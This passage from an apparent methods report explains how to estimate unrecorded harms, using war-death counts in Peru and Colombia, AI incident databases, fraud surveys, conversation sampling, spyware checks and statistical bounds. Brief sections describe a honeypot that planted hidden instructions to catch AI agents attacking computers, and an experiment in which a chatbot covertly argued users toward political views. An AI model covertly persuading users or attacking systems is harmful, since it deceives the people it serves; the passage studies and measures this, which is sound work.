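Adding lists makes it possible to model more complicated dependence between them but never removes this problem. Log-linear models, the traditional choice, assume that no interaction involves all the lists at once. A newer approach, the latent class model, assumes that cases fall into hidden groups and that the lists are independent within each group. *Estimating the Number of Fatal Victims of the Peruvian Internal Armed Conflict* (Manrique-Vallier, Ball and Sulmont, 2019) explains that every such model is fitted to recorded cases, so the estimate depends on how well the model extends to unrecorded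 ones. Extra lists also spread the cases more thinly across the possible combinations of lists. Seven lists have 127 possible combinations, and the Peruvian data had cases in only 60.

### Deaths in Peru's civil war

Courts and truth commissions have used these estimates for decades, including at the trials of Slobodan Milošević and the Guatemalan dictator Efraín Ríos Montt. Peru's Truth and Reconciliation Commission published one of the best-known estimates in 2003, to find out how many people had been victims of the war between the state and Shining Path from 1980 to 2000, and who had killed them.

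Ball and other researchers combined the commission's records with five other lists. Together these identified 21,951 dead. They estimated a total of 69,280 deaths, with a 95 per cent interval from 61,007 to 77,551. The commission attributed 46 per cent of the deaths to Shining Path, 30 per cent to the state and the rest to others.

The last row of the table comes from a later survey by Peru's women's ministry, which the commission did not have. The totals include victims of other or unknown perpetrators.

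| List | Killed by Shining Path | Killed by the state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth commission | 9,034 | 6,056 | 17,596 |
| Ombudsman's office | 198 | 3,620 | 3,965 |
| COMISEDH, a human rights organisation | 78 | 2,933 | 3,172 |
| CNDDHH, a human rights organisation | 110 | 1,865 | 2,092 |
| CEDAP, a human rights organisation | 294 | 664 | 962 |
| Red Cross | 27 | 65 | 405 |
| Women's ministry survey | 12,442 | 6,109 | 20,468 |

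Before the ministry's survey, almost nobody except the commission had recorded killings by Shining Path. The other five lists had only about 700 such entries between them, so the lists overlapped too little for a direct estimate in most of the country. The researchers therefore estimated the victims of both sides together, estimated the state's victims alone, and subtracted the second figure from the first to get an estimate of 31,331 killings by Shining Path.

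### The dispute between Rendón and the commission's researchers

The economist Silvio Rendón argued that this subtraction was unusual and overestimated the number of deaths. His objection has some basis, because the lists covered the two sides' victims very differently. Combining groups with such different coverage can inflate an estimate, as in the example where one list covers cities better and another covers villages better.

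The commission had divided its data into 59 strata, mostly by region. Rendón estimated Shining Path's killings directly in the nine strata with enough data and extrapolated to the other 50. His total was 18,341, with an interval from 15,637 to 21,045. If he was right, Shining Path had probably killed fewer people than the state, contrary to one of the commission's main findings.

Manrique-Vallier and Ball rejected his result for three reasons, which the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) summarises in *Reality and Risk in Our Mortality Study of the Peruvian TRC*. The nine strata were not typical of the country, his method performed worse in their simulations, and his estimate was lower than the number of killings already on record.

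The third and strongest reason comes from HRDAG's *The Statistics of Mortality Due to Conflict in Peru* (2019), which combines the ministry's survey with the 2003 data and uses a statistical model to fill in missing perpetrators. It finds 4,340 Shining Path killings in both sources, 6,294 only in the older data and 9,002 only in the survey. The total is 19,636, about 1,300 more than Rendón's estimate of all Shining Path killings, recorded and unrecorded.

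The two-list formula gives a total of about 32,691 from the same figures. Manrique-Vallier and Ball warn against relying on this number because the two sources were not independent and some deaths were easier to document than others.

Even the count of 19,636 depends on matching. If the researchers had missed many shared names, they would have counted some victims twice. They calculated that Rendón's estimate would be possible only if they had overlooked at least 2,600 matches beyond the roughly 4,100 they found. They thought this unlikely, since their matching had found 619 duplicates that the ministry had missed.

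The simulations are less conclusive. Manrique-Vallier and Ball (2020), in their *Supplemental Materials*, call both approaches "in principle sensible". The subtraction uses more data but requires a model that can handle two very different groups of victims, while Rendón's approach keeps the groups apart but leaves few cases in each. In six of his nine strata, Rendón's approach had the larger expected error whenever the true number was more than 30 per cent above the recorded one. But the simulations assumed that the main condition both methods rely on was true, so they do not show how the methods perform when it is false. Manrique-Vallier and Ball had also worked on the 2003 estimate and were defending their own results.

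### How the choice of model changed the Peruvian total

The ministry's survey let Manrique-Vallier and colleagues estimate Shining Path's killings without subtraction. They switched to a latent class model and tried several ways of dividing the data. For the last two rows below, the model also assigned each victim of an unknown perpetrator to one of the known groups.

| Analysis | Estimated deaths | 95 per cent interval |
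|---|---|---|
| Divided by perpetrator only | 80,562 | 67,470–111,808 |
| Divided by perpetrator and 12 regions | 64,212 | 56,634–73,063 |
| Divided by perpetrator and 26 regions | 59,900 | 56,518–67,089 |
| 26 regions, unknown perpetrators assigned, cautious version | 58,234 | 56,741–61,289 |
| 26 regions, unknown perpetrators assigned, less cautious version | 65,958 | 61,462–75,387 |

Dividing the country into regions lowered the first estimate by more than 16,000 deaths, nearly all of them attributed to the state. The last two rows differ only in what the researchers assumed before looking at the data. The cautious version assumes that lists are somewhat more likely to include any given death, so it estimates fewer unrecorded deaths. The researchers recommend this version, although its estimate of 58,234 lies outside the commission's original interval.

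Choices like these can let researchers pick the answer they prefer. To guard against this, two of the three researchers ran the calculations, while the third drew the smaller regions without seeing the results.

In both final versions, the estimate for Shining Path was about 34,000 killings, slightly more than the commission's figure and far more than Rendón's. The estimate for the state was about 22,000 in the cautious version and 29,000 in the other, so the probability that Shining Path killed more people than the state was almost 100 per cent in the first and about 90 per cent in the second. Rendón had identified a weakness in the commission's method, but the later data did not support his conclusion.

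Another re-analysis of the commission's data, *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024), estimated 69,970 deaths, with an interval from 64,528 to 75,413. Its agreement with the 2003 figure gives some support to the statistical methods, but is weaker evidence of how many people died in the war, because both estimates use the same lists and would miss the same victims.

### Colombia's truth commission and a correction

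Colombia's truth commission worked on a much larger scale. With a special war crimes court and HRDAG, it combined 112 datasets from government agencies, victims' groups and human rights organisations. Amado, Acero and colleagues (2022), in *Informe metodológico del proyecto conjunto JEP-CEV-HRDAG*, give these results:

| Abuse and period | Documented victims | Estimated total | 95 per cent interval |
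|---|---|---|---|
| Killings, 1985–2018 | 450,666 | 813,707 | 777,852–852,756 |
| Forced disappearances, 1985–2016 | 121,768 | 214,418 | 204,395–225,410 |
| Kidnappings, 1990–2018 | 50,770 | 82,765 | 74,768–92,849 |
| Recruitment of children, 1990–2017 | 16,238 | 32,806 | 27,101–40,828 |

On these figures, between half and about three fifths of the victims were on at least one list. The documented numbers are also partly estimates, because for 104,050 killings nobody had recorded whether the death was connected with the war. A model classified each of these killings by its similarity to other cases.

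The researchers made no estimate for forced displacement, although they had names for 7.75 million displaced people, far more than for any other abuse. Most of those records came from one government register, so the researchers could learn little from the other lists about the cases it had missed. They also found that sources tended to form clusters that documented the same cases and shared few with other clusters, a clear sign that the sources were not independent.

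After the project published its data in 2023, a government body found that one source included people affected only indirectly by the violence. Gargiulo, Amado and colleagues (2025), in *Actualización de los datos del proyecto conjunto JEP-CEV-HRDAG*, removed these people and reran the analysis. The estimate for killings fell by 22 per cent, to roughly 635,000, and the estimate for disappearances by 18 per cent, to roughly 176,000.

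The new figure for killings is far below the original interval of 777,852 to 852,756. The interval allowed for uncertainty in the model and for missing details, but not for people wrongly included on the lists. The proportions of victims by sex and by perpetrator hardly changed, nor did the estimates for kidnapping and child recruitment.

The mistaken entries mattered so much because most of them came from a single source. In the example of 600 scams, suppose that 50 of the 300 cases on the first list were not scams and that none of the 50 was on the second list. Removing them lowers the number of known scams by 50, from 500 to 450, but lowers the estimated total by 100, from 600 to 250 × 400 / 200, or 500. A case on only one list makes the overlap proportionally smaller, which raises the estimated number of cases on neither list.

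### Why AI incident databases are poor lists for this purpose

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of unrecorded AI incidents based on the overlap between incident databases. Allmendinger and colleagues matched entries across three databases to remove duplicates, which is some of the preparation such an estimate would need.

The main obstacle is that the databases draw on the same news stories. Suppose that 600 AI scams reach the news in a year. One database lists 300 of them, another lists 400, and 200 appear in both. The formula gives 600, which is the correct total for scams in the news but leaves out those that never reached it.

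If there are also 1,500 precise scams, each against one victim, that no newspaper covers and no list could include, the true total is 2,100 scams. The estimate is still 600, because n1, n2 and m haven't changed. If the databases had drawn independently from all 2,100 scams, they would have shared only about 57. Their much larger overlap makes them look nearly complete.

Adding a third database that used the same news would not reveal the mistake. The three would look independent because each had selected from the same 600 stories without regard to the others. The model would detect no dependence to correct, and its estimate would again be 600.

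The method can therefore reproduce the misleading trend it was supposed to correct. Suppose that the next year only 300 scams reach the news and the lists shrink to 150 and 200, with 100 scams on both, while the precise scams double to 3,000. The estimate halves to 300, although the actual number of scams rises from 2,100 to 3,300.

The estimate is little better if precise scams are very unlikely to appear in the databases, rather than certain not to. In the first year, if each of the 1,500 precise scams had an independent 1 per cent chance of reaching each database, each list would gain about 15 entries, the overlap would hardly change, and the estimate would rise to only about 650.

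Other problems push the estimate up. If one database accepts near misses and another does not, some entries have no possible match. Matching is also harder than it was in Peru, where researchers could compare victims' names and dates of death. News stories about scams often leave out the victim's name, which makes it hard to tell whether two articles about similar scams describe the same one. These errors could partly cancel the effect of shared news sources, but nobody knows by how much, so they do not make the estimate more reliable.

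The nearest published use in AI estimates actions missing from the activity logs of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the method on systems where a separate ledger gave the true number of actions. In the main live test, the 95 per cent interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 usable runs.

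In simulations by Theodoro, this success was easily lost. One of the three records could not show certain kinds of action. When the loss of log entries for those actions rose by a fifth, the interval contained the true number only 19 per cent of the time, yet it was barely wider than before. Matching entries by what the action did, without an exact identifier, reduced the success rate in one setting from about 95 to 40 per cent. Researchers studying AI incidents would have no ledger they could use to detect such failures.

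### Lists that would make the method useful

Better lists would come from sources that find cases in different ways. For fraud with cloned voices, these might be court files, helpline calls, forensic examinations of victims' phones and developers' records of misuse. A woman too ashamed to talk to a reporter might still call a helpline.

Lists that collect cases by different routes are not necessarily independent. If the helpline refers callers to a forensic laboratory, the two lists will share more cases than independent lists would. Recording each referral would let researchers exclude the cases that reached the laboratory only because the helpline sent them.

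The organisations would also have to share enough detail to match cases across their lists. In Peru, the anonymised data the commission had published were not sufficient, so Manrique-Vallier and colleagues obtained the victims' names through an agreement with the Ombudsman's office. A trusted body could hold confidential AI records in the same way. Developers' records would still be difficult to match, because they identify the abuser's account but often not the victim.

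Researchers would have to decide whether to count incidents or victims, since one database entry may describe a scam with thousands of victims. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) addresses a similar problem with shipwrecks and other incidents that kill migrants by estimating the number of unrecorded incidents and the number of deaths in them separately. For AI harms, it would be a mistake to assume that unrecorded incidents have as many victims on average as recorded ones, because large incidents are more likely to be recorded.

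Broad and precise harms need separate estimates for the same reason that Peru's researchers separated victims of the state from victims of Shining Path. A single estimate would mostly reflect the broad cases, which make up most of the lists. In Colombia, HRDAG has similarly estimated killings of social leaders, such as community organisers, separately from other killings.

Estimating precise harms separately requires enough cases that appear on both lists, and there may be too few. Suppose a helpline has 20 precise cases and a court has 30. If they share three, the estimated total is 200. If they share two, it is 300, and if they share one, it is 600. Missing a single match can double the estimate, and if the lists share no cases, the formula can't produce one. Researchers could then still publish an estimate for broad harm, provided they made clear that it excluded precise harm.

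## Surveys, random samples, decoys and device checks

Overlap estimates use lists of reported cases, but researchers can also look for harm without waiting for reports. They can survey a random sample of people about their experiences, inspect a sample of posts or conversations, set up decoys for abusers, or check phones for spyware.

### Fraud victims who never complain

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has surveyed adults about fraud several times. In the 2017 survey, 15.9 per cent of respondents had been victims, or about 40 million adults by the FTC's estimate. *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021) used the surveys from 2005, 2011 and 2017 to find out whom victims told. About 45 per cent complained to somebody other than family and friends, usually the seller or a payment company. Fewer than 3 per cent of victims complained to a government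 body, so official complaint files would have missed the rest.

Surveys can also show which frauds the complaints underrepresent. About 20 per cent of people cheated by debt-relief schemes complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of people who bought fraudulent weight-loss products. The ratio of these rates, b/p, is above 20, so twenty weight-loss frauds could replace each debt-relief fraud without raising the number of complaints. Both are mass-market frauds, so detection can vary this much even when fraudsters don't choose victims individually.

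The overall complaint rate hardly changed across the three surveys, which supports comparing totals from those years. But the last survey took place before voice cloning became cheap, and victims of newer scams may behave differently.

Where victims live may also affect how often they complain. Consumer Action's *New report* (2018) describes an FTC study which found that, relative to how often they were victims, people in heavily Black areas were 44 per cent less likely to complain and people in heavily Hispanic areas 36 per cent less likely. Anderson also found that Latinos complained less, although the differences between racial and ethnic groups were not statistically significant overall. If the area figures are right, a swindler who targets a heavily Hispanic neighbourhood will produce fewer complaints than one who cheats the same number of people elsewhere.

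Some organisations try to correct for missing complaints without a new survey. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) puts the true losses for 2025 at $148.2 billion, up 25.8 per cent in a year, while losses reported to the FBI rose by 26 per cent. The federation's estimates for all scams, cryptocurrency scams and AI-enabled fraud are each about seven times the FBI's figures, so it seems to have multiplied them all by the same number. An estimate made this way follows the trend in complaints, so it would fall if victims simply stopped reporting.

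The right multiplier is also very uncertain. ConsumerAffairs' *Older Americans lost $2.4 billion to scams in 2024, FTC says* reports that the FTC estimates older Americans' true losses in 2024 at between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion.

Surveys miss victims who do not know they are being cheated. Through a programme called Operation Level Up, the FBI contacts people who appear to be paying into fake cryptocurrency investments. The FBI has said that most of the victims it reached did not know they were being scammed. A survey taken just before the FBI contacted them would not have counted most of them as victims.

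### Have phishing complaints fallen while losses rose?

Phishing means sending messages that pose as a real company to obtain passwords or payment details. If fraudsters switched from mass emails to carefully researched ones, complaints might fall while losses rose. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, shows this pattern when combined with earlier editions. The last column shows the average loss per complaint.

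| Year | Phishing and spoofing complaints | Reported losses | Loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 342,494 | $126.4 million | $369 |
| 2022 | 321,136 | $160.0 million | $498 |
| 2023 | 298,878 | $18.7 million | $63 |
| 2024 | 193,407 | $70.0 million | $362 |
| 2025 | 191,561 | $215.8 million | $1,127 |

Complaints fell by 44 per cent over the four years, while losses rose by 71 per cent. But much of the fall in complaints may have come from the United Kingdom. The FBI received 288,355 complaints of all kinds from there in 2023, 102,692 in 2024, according to its report for that year, and 4,106 in 2025.

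The FBI does not say how many of the British complaints concerned phishing. The rest of the world therefore sent between about 10,500 phishing complaints in 2023, if all the British complaints concerned phishing, and 298,878, if none did. For 2025 the same calculation gives 187,455 to 191,561. Phishing complaints from outside Britain may have fallen by more than a third or risen about eighteenfold.

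The ages of complainants suggest a rise. The number of people who complained of phishing and gave an age under 60 grew from about 10,000 in 2024 to about 104,000 in 2025. Complaints about other common types of crime grew far more slowly in that age group. Giving an age is optional, so a change in the complaint form could account for some of the increase.

Losses also grew less than a comparison with 2023 suggests, because losses that year were unusually low. The 2025 figure is only 35 per cent above the 2022 figure, and a few very large thefts could account for that difference. The FBI gives each complaint a single crime type, so when a phishing message leads someone into a fake investment, the case may be counted as investment fraud rather than phishing.

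Complaints about investment fraud, the most costly category, rose by 84 per cent between 2023 and 2025, while the average loss stayed between about $115,000 and $140,000. Because investment fraud does not show the same pattern as phishing, the phishing figures are weak evidence that fraudsters switched from broad to precise methods.

### Fake nudes of young people

Surveys are especially useful when victims are too ashamed to report. Thorn, an American child-protection organisation, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). Six per cent of the teenagers said that someone had made a fake nude of them, and 10 per cent knew a victim personally.

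The United States has more than 20 million people aged 13 to 17, so 6 per cent would be over a million victims. In 2025, people under 18 sent the FBI 355 complaints that mentioned AI, for crimes of every kind. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because Thorn asked about any time in a person's life and most families would go to a school or a platform before the FBI. But even if the million cases were spread evenly over five years, the FBI would have heard of fewer than one in 500.

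Young people also overestimate how readily they would ask for help. ConnectSafely's *Deepfake Nudes*, citing Thorn's data, reports that 72 per cent expected to tell a trusted adult, but only 48 per cent of victims had done so. Thorn's *2025 youth perspectives on online safety* (2026), from a survey of 1,000 people aged 9 to 17, found that preteens had become less likely to tell anyone about a sexual experience online. If that continues, schools and police could receive fewer reports even if the abuse stays the same or grows.

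Surveys of this size are better at showing that a problem is common than at measuring its trend. If the share of victims rose from 6 to 8 per cent between two surveys of 1,000 people, that would be an increase of a third, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

A girl who does not know that a classmate keeps a fake nude of her cannot report it in a survey. Researchers can also ask people whether they have made such images, as Thorn did, but few respondents admitted to it.

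Surveys can help measure exposure as well as harm. Mengesha and colleagues suggest estimating how many people face voice-clone fraud by combining census data on age with survey data on who receives scam attempts.

### Random samples of posts and conversations

Large platforms draw a random sample of views to estimate how much rule-breaking content people see. A post can enter the sample without anyone reporting it. Reviewers check what was on the screen, and the estimated prevalence is the share of views that showed rule-breaking content. When Facebook first published this figure for hate speech, for the third quarter of 2020, it was 10 or 11 views in every 10,000.

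A sample of views gives most weight to content with a large audience. One fake video with a million views counts as much as 200,000 fake nudes each seen by five classmates. If such videos disappeared and the number of fake nudes doubled, the platform might report an improvement. Sampling posts instead of views would give each image equal weight but still miss images that people share in encrypted chats.

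AI developers can sample conversations. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in late September 2026. About 0.51 per cent concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 per cent (about 25 conversations) included a request for advice on how to vote.

A harm can easily be rarer than that. If it occurs in a share p of all conversations, the chance that n randomly chosen conversations contain no case is

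(1 − p)^n

If the true rate is about 3/n, a random sample of n conversations has a 5 per cent chance of containing no cases. Researchers who find no cases in the sample can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. To rule out a rate above 1 in 100,000, they would have to check about 300,000 conversations and find no cases.

Even that result is compatible with a lot of harm. On a service with 100 million conversations a week, a rate of 1 in 100,000 means 1,000 harmful conversations. Measuring a trend is harder still, because an increase from three cases in one year's sample to six in the next may be due to chance.

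The 3/n rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every case. If they recognise half, the limit doubles to 6/n. A classifier that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000 would raise about 300 false alarms in a sample of 300,000, which could make three real cases hard to find.

Researchers can reduce the work by sampling more heavily where they expect harm. Suppose a filter picks out 1 per cent of conversations, including 90 per cent of the harmful ones. Harm is 90 times as common in that group as in conversations overall, so a much smaller sample will contain some cases. Researchers would still need to sample the other 99 per cent, because abusers who disguise their requests well are most likely to be there. For example, a swindler who asks for help with a warm letter to a widow may look like any other user until someone reads the rest of the account's history.

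### Decoys for attackers

A honeypot is a computer that security researchers set up for attackers to find. It has no legitimate users, so almost anyone who tries to get in is an attacker, and the researchers can record every step.

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, adapted the method to find attacks by AI agents. Its honeypot contained hidden instructions that a language model might follow but an ordinary attack program would ignore. The researchers also measured response times, because a model answers such an instruction faster than a person can. In about three months around the end of 2024, they recorded more than 8 million attack attempts and identified eight possible AI agents.

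That number is out of date because agents have become far more capable. It was also a minimum, since an agent that ignored the hidden instructions would have looked like an ordinary program. Newer agents may be better at ignoring such instructions, so a repeat of the experiment could detect a smaller share of the agents that attack.

Honeypots mainly attract attackers who try every computer they can find. A spy who wants one journalist's emails has no reason to attack an unrelated server. Decoy phone numbers and invented fraud victims have the same limitation. They may receive thousands of mass scam calls, but a swindler who researches victims will look for a real grandparent whose grandson's voice is online and can be cloned. A fall in attacks on decoys could therefore mean that abusers have become more selective.

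### Paired tests for discrimination

An applicant who never hears back from an employer cannot know whether someone with a different name would have got an interview. Researchers can find out by sending applications that are alike except for the name.

In an experiment published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. They randomly gave each résumé a name typical of either white or Black Americans. Employers responded to 9.7 per cent of the résumés with white-sounding names and 6.5 per cent of those with Black-sounding names. This difference between the groups was evidence of discrimination that no single rejection could provide.

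The method needs many applications. With ten résumés in each group, the researchers would have expected about one response to each group, which is too few for a useful comparison.

Testing hiring software is quicker than testing employers because nobody has to wait for a reply. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington changed the names on résumés and had three language models rank them for various jobs. In results published in 2024, the models favoured white-associated names in 85 per cent of the tests. This shows a bias in the models, but the number of people harmed depends on how many employers use the models and how closely those employers follow the rankings. Testers will also miss discrimination based on anything they did not vary, such as a postcode or a gap in employment.

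### Checking phones for spyware

Advanced spyware can infect a phone without its owner touching anything, but it may leave traces in the phone's records. Most known cases were discovered because someone became suspicious and asked a laboratory or a digital rights group for help. Journalists and activists are more likely than others to know about such help, so they may be overrepresented among known victims.

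In 2021 a group of news organisations investigated Pegasus, spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group. They had a leaked list of about 50,000 phone numbers that NSO's customers may have considered for surveillance. Amnesty International examined 67 phones belonging to people on the list. It found signs of infection on 23 and of attempted infection on another 14. Tests on the other 30 were inconclusive, in several cases because the owner had replaced the phone.

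In 2024, the security company iVerify searched more broadly, using an app that lets people scan their own phones, and found seven Pegasus infections in 2,500 scans. The company said the targets included business leaders and government officials as well as the activists and journalists familiar from earlier cases. Wider scanning can thus reveal kinds of victims who rarely take their phones to a laboratory.

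| Who was checked | Phones | Signs of infection or attempted infection |
|---|---|---|
| People on the leaked list | 67 | 37 (55%) |
| Users of a scanning app | 2,500 | 7 (0.3%) |

Neither percentage applies to the public, because people who install a scanning app are probably more worried about spyware than most, and often have reason to be. Applying iVerify's rate to a billion phones would give 2.8 million infections, far more than is plausible for a product that governments buy to watch selected people.

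A random sample of all phones would be of little use. If spyware were on one phone in 100,000, researchers would have to examine 300,000 phones to find about three infections. They could learn more by sampling a high-risk group. If they checked the phones of 300 randomly chosen journalists in one country and found no infections, the 3/n rule would put the rate below 1 per cent, provided nearly all those chosen took part and the test was reliable.

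The reliability of device checks is a serious problem because spyware makers learn to remove the traces their software leaves. A device may pass a check only because the check was designed to detect an older version of the spyware.

### An experiment on covert persuasion

People may not notice a chatbot slowly changing their opinions, so complaints are a poor measure of chatbots' influence. Researchers can measure this influence by randomly assigning people to different chatbots and comparing their opinions afterwards.

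Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 participants into groups. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot covertly argued against some participants' views on universal basic income (regular government payments to everyone), raising the subject only when it fit naturally into a conversation. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

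| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for a monthly payment of $1,500 | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95 per cent interval for the change in support | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |

Hidden influence can therefore be small even when a chatbot has weeks to exert it. One reason is that the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four in ten participants in the covert group never encountered the subject. When it did come up, the relevant sentences had a median length of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

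The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference in lasting effect, because the researchers measured opinions immediately after the open conversation but weeks after many of the covert messages. In a separate test on attitudes to social media, a persuasive chatbot's effect shrank by about 40 per cent in three weeks. But even among participants whose conversations had offered an opening for a covert message within a day of the final survey, the covert effect was less than a third of the open one.

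The persuasion was also not entirely hidden. People in the covert group were slightly more likely to say the chatbot seemed biased or was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. They also knew they were in a study. A more forceful chatbot might change more minds, but more users would probably notice the persuasion.

Small effects can matter when they reach many people. A shift of one percentage point among 100 million users would amount to a million people, although the interval also includes zero. The instruction was deliberately mild, and a company that trained its model to persuade might produce a larger effect.

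The experiment measured what would happen if a company tried this, not whether any company does. Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could repeatedly ask a chatbot the same questions and look for changes in its political answers. This should work if the company steers everyone, but if it steers only undecided voters in one district, an auditor's account might receive neutral answers.

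### Archives and leaks as later checks

Perpetrators' own records sometimes show, years later, how complete earlier counts were. The leaked American military log showed how many single-victim attacks Iraq Body Count had missed. In Guatemala, investigators found the National Police archive in 2005. It held around 80 million pages, too many to read, so statisticians drew random samples of documents to study what the police had recorded.

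A perpetrator's records also have gaps. The American log lacked many deaths that the press had reported, and police officers may not record an illegal killing or may burn the file. Archives are most useful alongside other sources, for example as one of the lists in an overlap estimate.

AI developers' logs could one day serve as similar archives. A researcher with access to several years of conversations could apply one definition of abuse to all of them, or look for a type of fraud that nobody recognised at the time. This would require companies to keep the conversations, which conflicts with users' interest in having them deleted.

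### The privacy cost of looking

When researchers check 300,000 conversations to rule out a rare harm, most of the conversations will probably be harmless, including some about illness, marriage or a user's employer. Examining a journalist's phone can expose confidential sources. The people most at risk from surveillance may have the strongest reasons to refuse to take part, and if they refuse, the sample will underrepresent them.

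Governments can also use detection tools for repression. Harrison and Wisniak (2026), in *How AI is Powering Transnational Repression*, write that Egypt reportedly deployed an AI system to scan social media and messaging services, including WhatsApp, for 26 categories of content, ranging from defamation of religion to calls for protest. A system built to find fraud in private messages could search for protest organisers if its instructions were changed. Harrison and Wisniak add that people whom governments target abroad often face serious risks if they report being targeted, so even a voluntary register of victims could endanger them if those governments obtained it.

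The methods differ greatly in how much they intrude. A honeypot contains nobody's private messages, and a paired test uses invented applicants, though it takes up employers' time. Survey respondents can decline to answer. Developers can have software classify conversations and release only totals, so that no person reads the conversations, but this makes errors harder for outsiders to check. Phone owners can run a scan themselves and share only the result.

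Inspection can also distort what it measures. If users learn that a company reads a sample of conversations about self-harm, some may stop asking for help, and abusers may move to models on their own computers. The measured rate of harm would then fall even if people were no safer.

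## Judging whether a change in counts is a change in harm

Anyone who publishes a falling count can calculate how far detection would have to drop before the fall no longer meant less harm.

### The break-even test

Let C1 and C2 be the recorded counts for two years, and d1 and d2 the average detection probabilities. Actual harm is then about C1/d1 in the first year and C2/d2 in the second. Harm fell only if

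d2/d1 > C2/C1

In the invented example where the count fell from 304 to 150, C2/C1 is 0.49. Harm would have fallen only if the average detection rate in the second year was more than 49 per cent of its first-year level. It was about 31 per cent, so harm rose.

A publisher who does not know d2/d1 can still work out how far the mix of abuses would have to shift for the count to fall with no change in harm. In the example, where detection was 30 per cent for broad events and 2 per cent for precise ones, precise events would have to rise from 17 per cent of all harm in the first year to 62.5 per cent. A publisher with good reason to think the shift was smaller than this could conclude that harm fell. In the example, however, the shift was larger, with the share reaching 79 per cent.

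When a count rises, harm has risen only if the share of cases detected grew by a smaller factor than the count did. The AI Incident Database recorded 149 incidents in 2023 and 362 in 2025, or 2.43 times as many. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) presents these figures as an acceleration of documented harm and adds that they are severe underestimates. If they are, the trend is less certain, because a database that records 1 per cent of cases could reach 2.43 per cent through wider press coverage alone. A database that already records half of all cases could at most double its share, so better detection could not explain the whole increase.

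Tests of statistical significance do not help with this problem. The drop from 304 to 150 is far too large to be due to chance, yet it is still misleading about whether harm rose or fell. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, distinguishes statistical imprecision, which shrinks with more data, from identification problems, which more data of the same kind cannot solve.

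Detection can also vary when nobody is hiding anything. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen et al., 2026) compared monthly counts of these reports with monthly counts of the AI Incident Database's entries on self-driving cars from 2019 to early 2025. The correlation was only 0.12 and was not statistically significant, even allowing for delays of up to six months. The comparison is imperfect because the database also covers other states and monthly counts as low as zero to four are noisy, so yearly totals might agree better.

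### Bounds on a trend

Analysts often don't know the detection probability but can defend a range for it. Suppose the probability was between 0.20 and 0.30 in the first year of the example and between 0.05 and 0.25 in the second.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded count | 304 | 150 |
| Detection probability | 0.20–0.30 | 0.05–0.25 |
| Actual harm | 1,013–1,520 | 600–3,000 |

Harm may have fallen by 61 per cent or almost tripled, so the direction of the change is unknown. If researchers could establish that detection in the second year was at least 0.15, they would know that harm fell, because it could not have exceeded 1,000 events that year, which is below the minimum for the first year.

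Economists call this approach partial identification. Researchers start with the data and the weakest assumptions they can defend, then show how much each stronger assumption narrows the range. Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility" is that conclusions become less believable as their assumptions get stronger.

*Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (Manski and Molinari, 2020) applied the approach early in the pandemic. By 6 April 2020, Illinois had tested about 0.5 per cent of its population, so the test results alone showed almost nothing about everyone else. Manski and Molinari assumed that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people, because most tests went to people with symptoms or known contact with an infected person. This put the infection rate between 0.1 and 51.7 per cent. Even a range that wide can be useful. In Italy, the same method put the death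 rate among infected people at no more than 8.6 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent among confirmed cases.

The minimum was easy to find from confirmed cases, but the maximum depended on assumptions about untested people. A maximum is even harder to find for AI harms. If 30 per cent of broad harms are detected, and precise harms are no easier to detect, then 150 entries imply at least 500 events. Calculating a maximum would also require a defensible minimum detection probability. *Changes-in-Changes for Ordered Choice Models with Underreporting* (2024) similarly finds that bounds on comparisons over time become uninformative without some limit on underreporting.

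Combining sources can narrow the range. Suppose a survey puts detection in the second year between 0.05 and 0.20, and an estimate from overlapping lists puts it between 0.15 and 0.50. If both are right, detection was between 0.15 and 0.20 and harm was between 750 and 1,000 events, so harm fell. The list estimate settled the direction, although it was less precise than the survey. If the two ranges had not overlapped, at least one would have rested on a false assumption.

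Estimating a separate range of harm for each year can overstate the uncertainty about how harm changed. Suppose the detection rate could have been from 5 to 50 per cent, but the same editors used the same sources throughout and can show that the rate changed by no more than a fifth either way. The yearly ranges for harm would overlap heavily, yet harm in the second year must have been between 41 and 62 per cent of its earlier level. Publishers should calculate bounds on the change where they can.

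*Instrumental Variables* (2014) calls Manski's approach principled but warns that researchers who report only bounds may leave out useful information. Two datasets can produce the same bounds even though one contains clear evidence about a subgroup and the other contains none. Reporting separate bounds for broad and precise harm keeps some of that information. The figures below assume detection rates of 25 to 35 per cent for broad events and 1 to 5 per cent for precise ones in both years.

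| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Broad events | 857–1,200 | 343–480 |
| Precise events | 80–400 | 600–3,000 |
| All events | 937–1,600 | 943–3,480 |

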